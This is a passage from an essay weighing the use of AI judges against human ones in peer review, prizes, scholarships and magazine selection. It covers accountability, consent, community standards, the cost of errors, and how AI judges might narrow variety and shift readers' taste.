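Someone can accept all the evidence for AI judges and still want people to decide, partly because people can be held accountable. The essay *AI's latest casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to a person who answers for it. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, the rules of a quantum information conference, requires reviewers to evaluate each submission personally and makes them fully responsible for every score. An author can question the reviewer, and the conference can stop inviting a careless one. An AI judge can produce an explanation, but it has no reputation or position to lose.

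Accountability doesn't always require a person to make each decision. A hospital is accountable for its blood tests even though a machine analyses the samples. An editor could be accountable for an AI judge if she had chosen and tested it, she could overrule it, and rejected writers could appeal. Requiring her to sign every decision might achieve less. If she signs 500 rejections a day without reading the stories, writers have somebody to blame, but nobody has checked the decisions.

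Consent also matters. A writer who enters a contest expecting human jurors can reasonably complain if an AI picks the winner, even if it picks well. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice that the machine learning conference ICML gave authors in 2026. For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors barred reviewers from using AI. For the rest, the authors allowed reviewers to use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

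Some authors who asked for AI-free reviews probably didn't get them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rules reported a forbidden use. In an experiment that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of the two policies, the policy made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted. The authors still have reason to complain, because they had asked for reviewers who wouldn't use AI and the conference had promised to provide them.

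Consent carries less weight when people can't refuse. A pupil in Texas can't choose a different state test, so taking the one she is given doesn't show that she accepts the software. Consent also isn't enough when the decision affects others. If researchers agree to have an AI review their drug trial because they expect it to be lenient, the patients who will take the drug haven't agreed to that review.

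The third reason is that a community may have a right to set its own standards. Poets who argue over a prize are partly deciding what they want poetry to be, and the arguments can change their minds. An AI judge that predicted their vote perfectly wouldn't replace that debate, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election. Junior jurors also learn the community's standards by taking part. This reason is strongest where the constitution claim is most plausible.

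A community's right to set standards doesn't entitle it to apply them badly. If the poets decide that plagiarised poems can't win, and an AI judge finds that their winner copied a poem from 1974, they can't dismiss the finding by appealing to their authority over taste. The right also covers only the community's own affairs. Engineers may decide what counts as an elegant flood barrier, but they have no special right to decide how much risk the town should accept.

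### Who pays for worse judgement

Keeping a less accurate human judge also harms people. Suppose a university awards 100 scholarships a year, and a human panel gives 20 of them to the wrong candidates, while an AI judge would give only 10 to the wrong candidates. Keeping the panel would deny scholarships to ten more deserving students a year. These students lose as much as a student whom an AI rejects, but they complain less because nobody can identify them unless the university runs both judges and later finds out who was right.

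This reply is strongest where the standard doesn't depend on the judges and mistakes harm other people, as with medical advice or flood barriers. Patients would need a very good reason to accept more wrong diagnoses so that a doctor could decide. The reply is weak for the poetry prize. If the prize goes to whatever the jurors admire most after discussion, an AI that disagrees with them hasn't found a more deserving winner by that standard.

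People can also make the final decision while still benefiting from the AI judge's accuracy. The GRE does this by sending an essay to a second person when the program and the first marker disagree. A scholarship panel could reconsider every candidate on whom it and the AI judge differed, and record its reasons for overruling the AI. If later results showed that the panel was usually wrong in those cases, the students would have evidence for changing the rule. Spangher and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in tasks where written criteria capture less of what people prefer. This advice applies mainly to AI judges that work from a rubric.

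### When AI judges change the readers

People make different mistakes, so one judge may accept unusual work that another rejects. If ten magazines each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a strange but good story, the chance that at least one accepts it is 65%. If all ten use the same AI judge, and that judge has a 10% chance of accepting the story, the chance stays at 10% because every magazine gets the same verdict.

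Using different AI models may not restore much variety. In the study of *Nature* papers, Kim and colleagues used models from three different companies and found that pairs of AI reviewers raised similar criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had made, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel widened the range of criticisms, but replacing the panel with three AI reviewers would probably narrow it.

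Writing shows a similar pattern. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, gave some writers story ideas from an AI model. On average, readers rated these writers' stories higher than those of writers without AI ideas, but the stories were also more alike. An editor judging each story separately would notice the improvement but not the similarity.

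If AI judges choose most of what people read, they may also change what people like. James Cutting (2003) showed students Impressionist paintings for a few seconds each during lectures on other subjects. By the end of the course, the students tended to prefer the paintings he had shown more often. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, repeated the experiment with the sentimental landscapes of Thomas Kinkade, and students liked those less the more they saw them. So repeated exposure to the prose that AI judges favour might make readers like it more or less. Both experiments used pictures and lasted only as long as a university course, so they don't show how years of reading would affect taste.

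If readers come to like it, an AI judge's agreement with new human ratings will rise even if the judge hasn't improved. Johnson's test of time has the same problem with the readers of 2126.

A magazine could measure how much its AI judge influences readers' taste. For a year, it could send a random half of its subscribers issues with stories the AI judge chose, and the other half issues with stories its editors chose. Both groups would then choose between the same pairs of new stories. If the first group agreed with the AI judge more often than the second did, the judge's selections probably changed their taste, and the magazine should use the second group's choices to test the judge.
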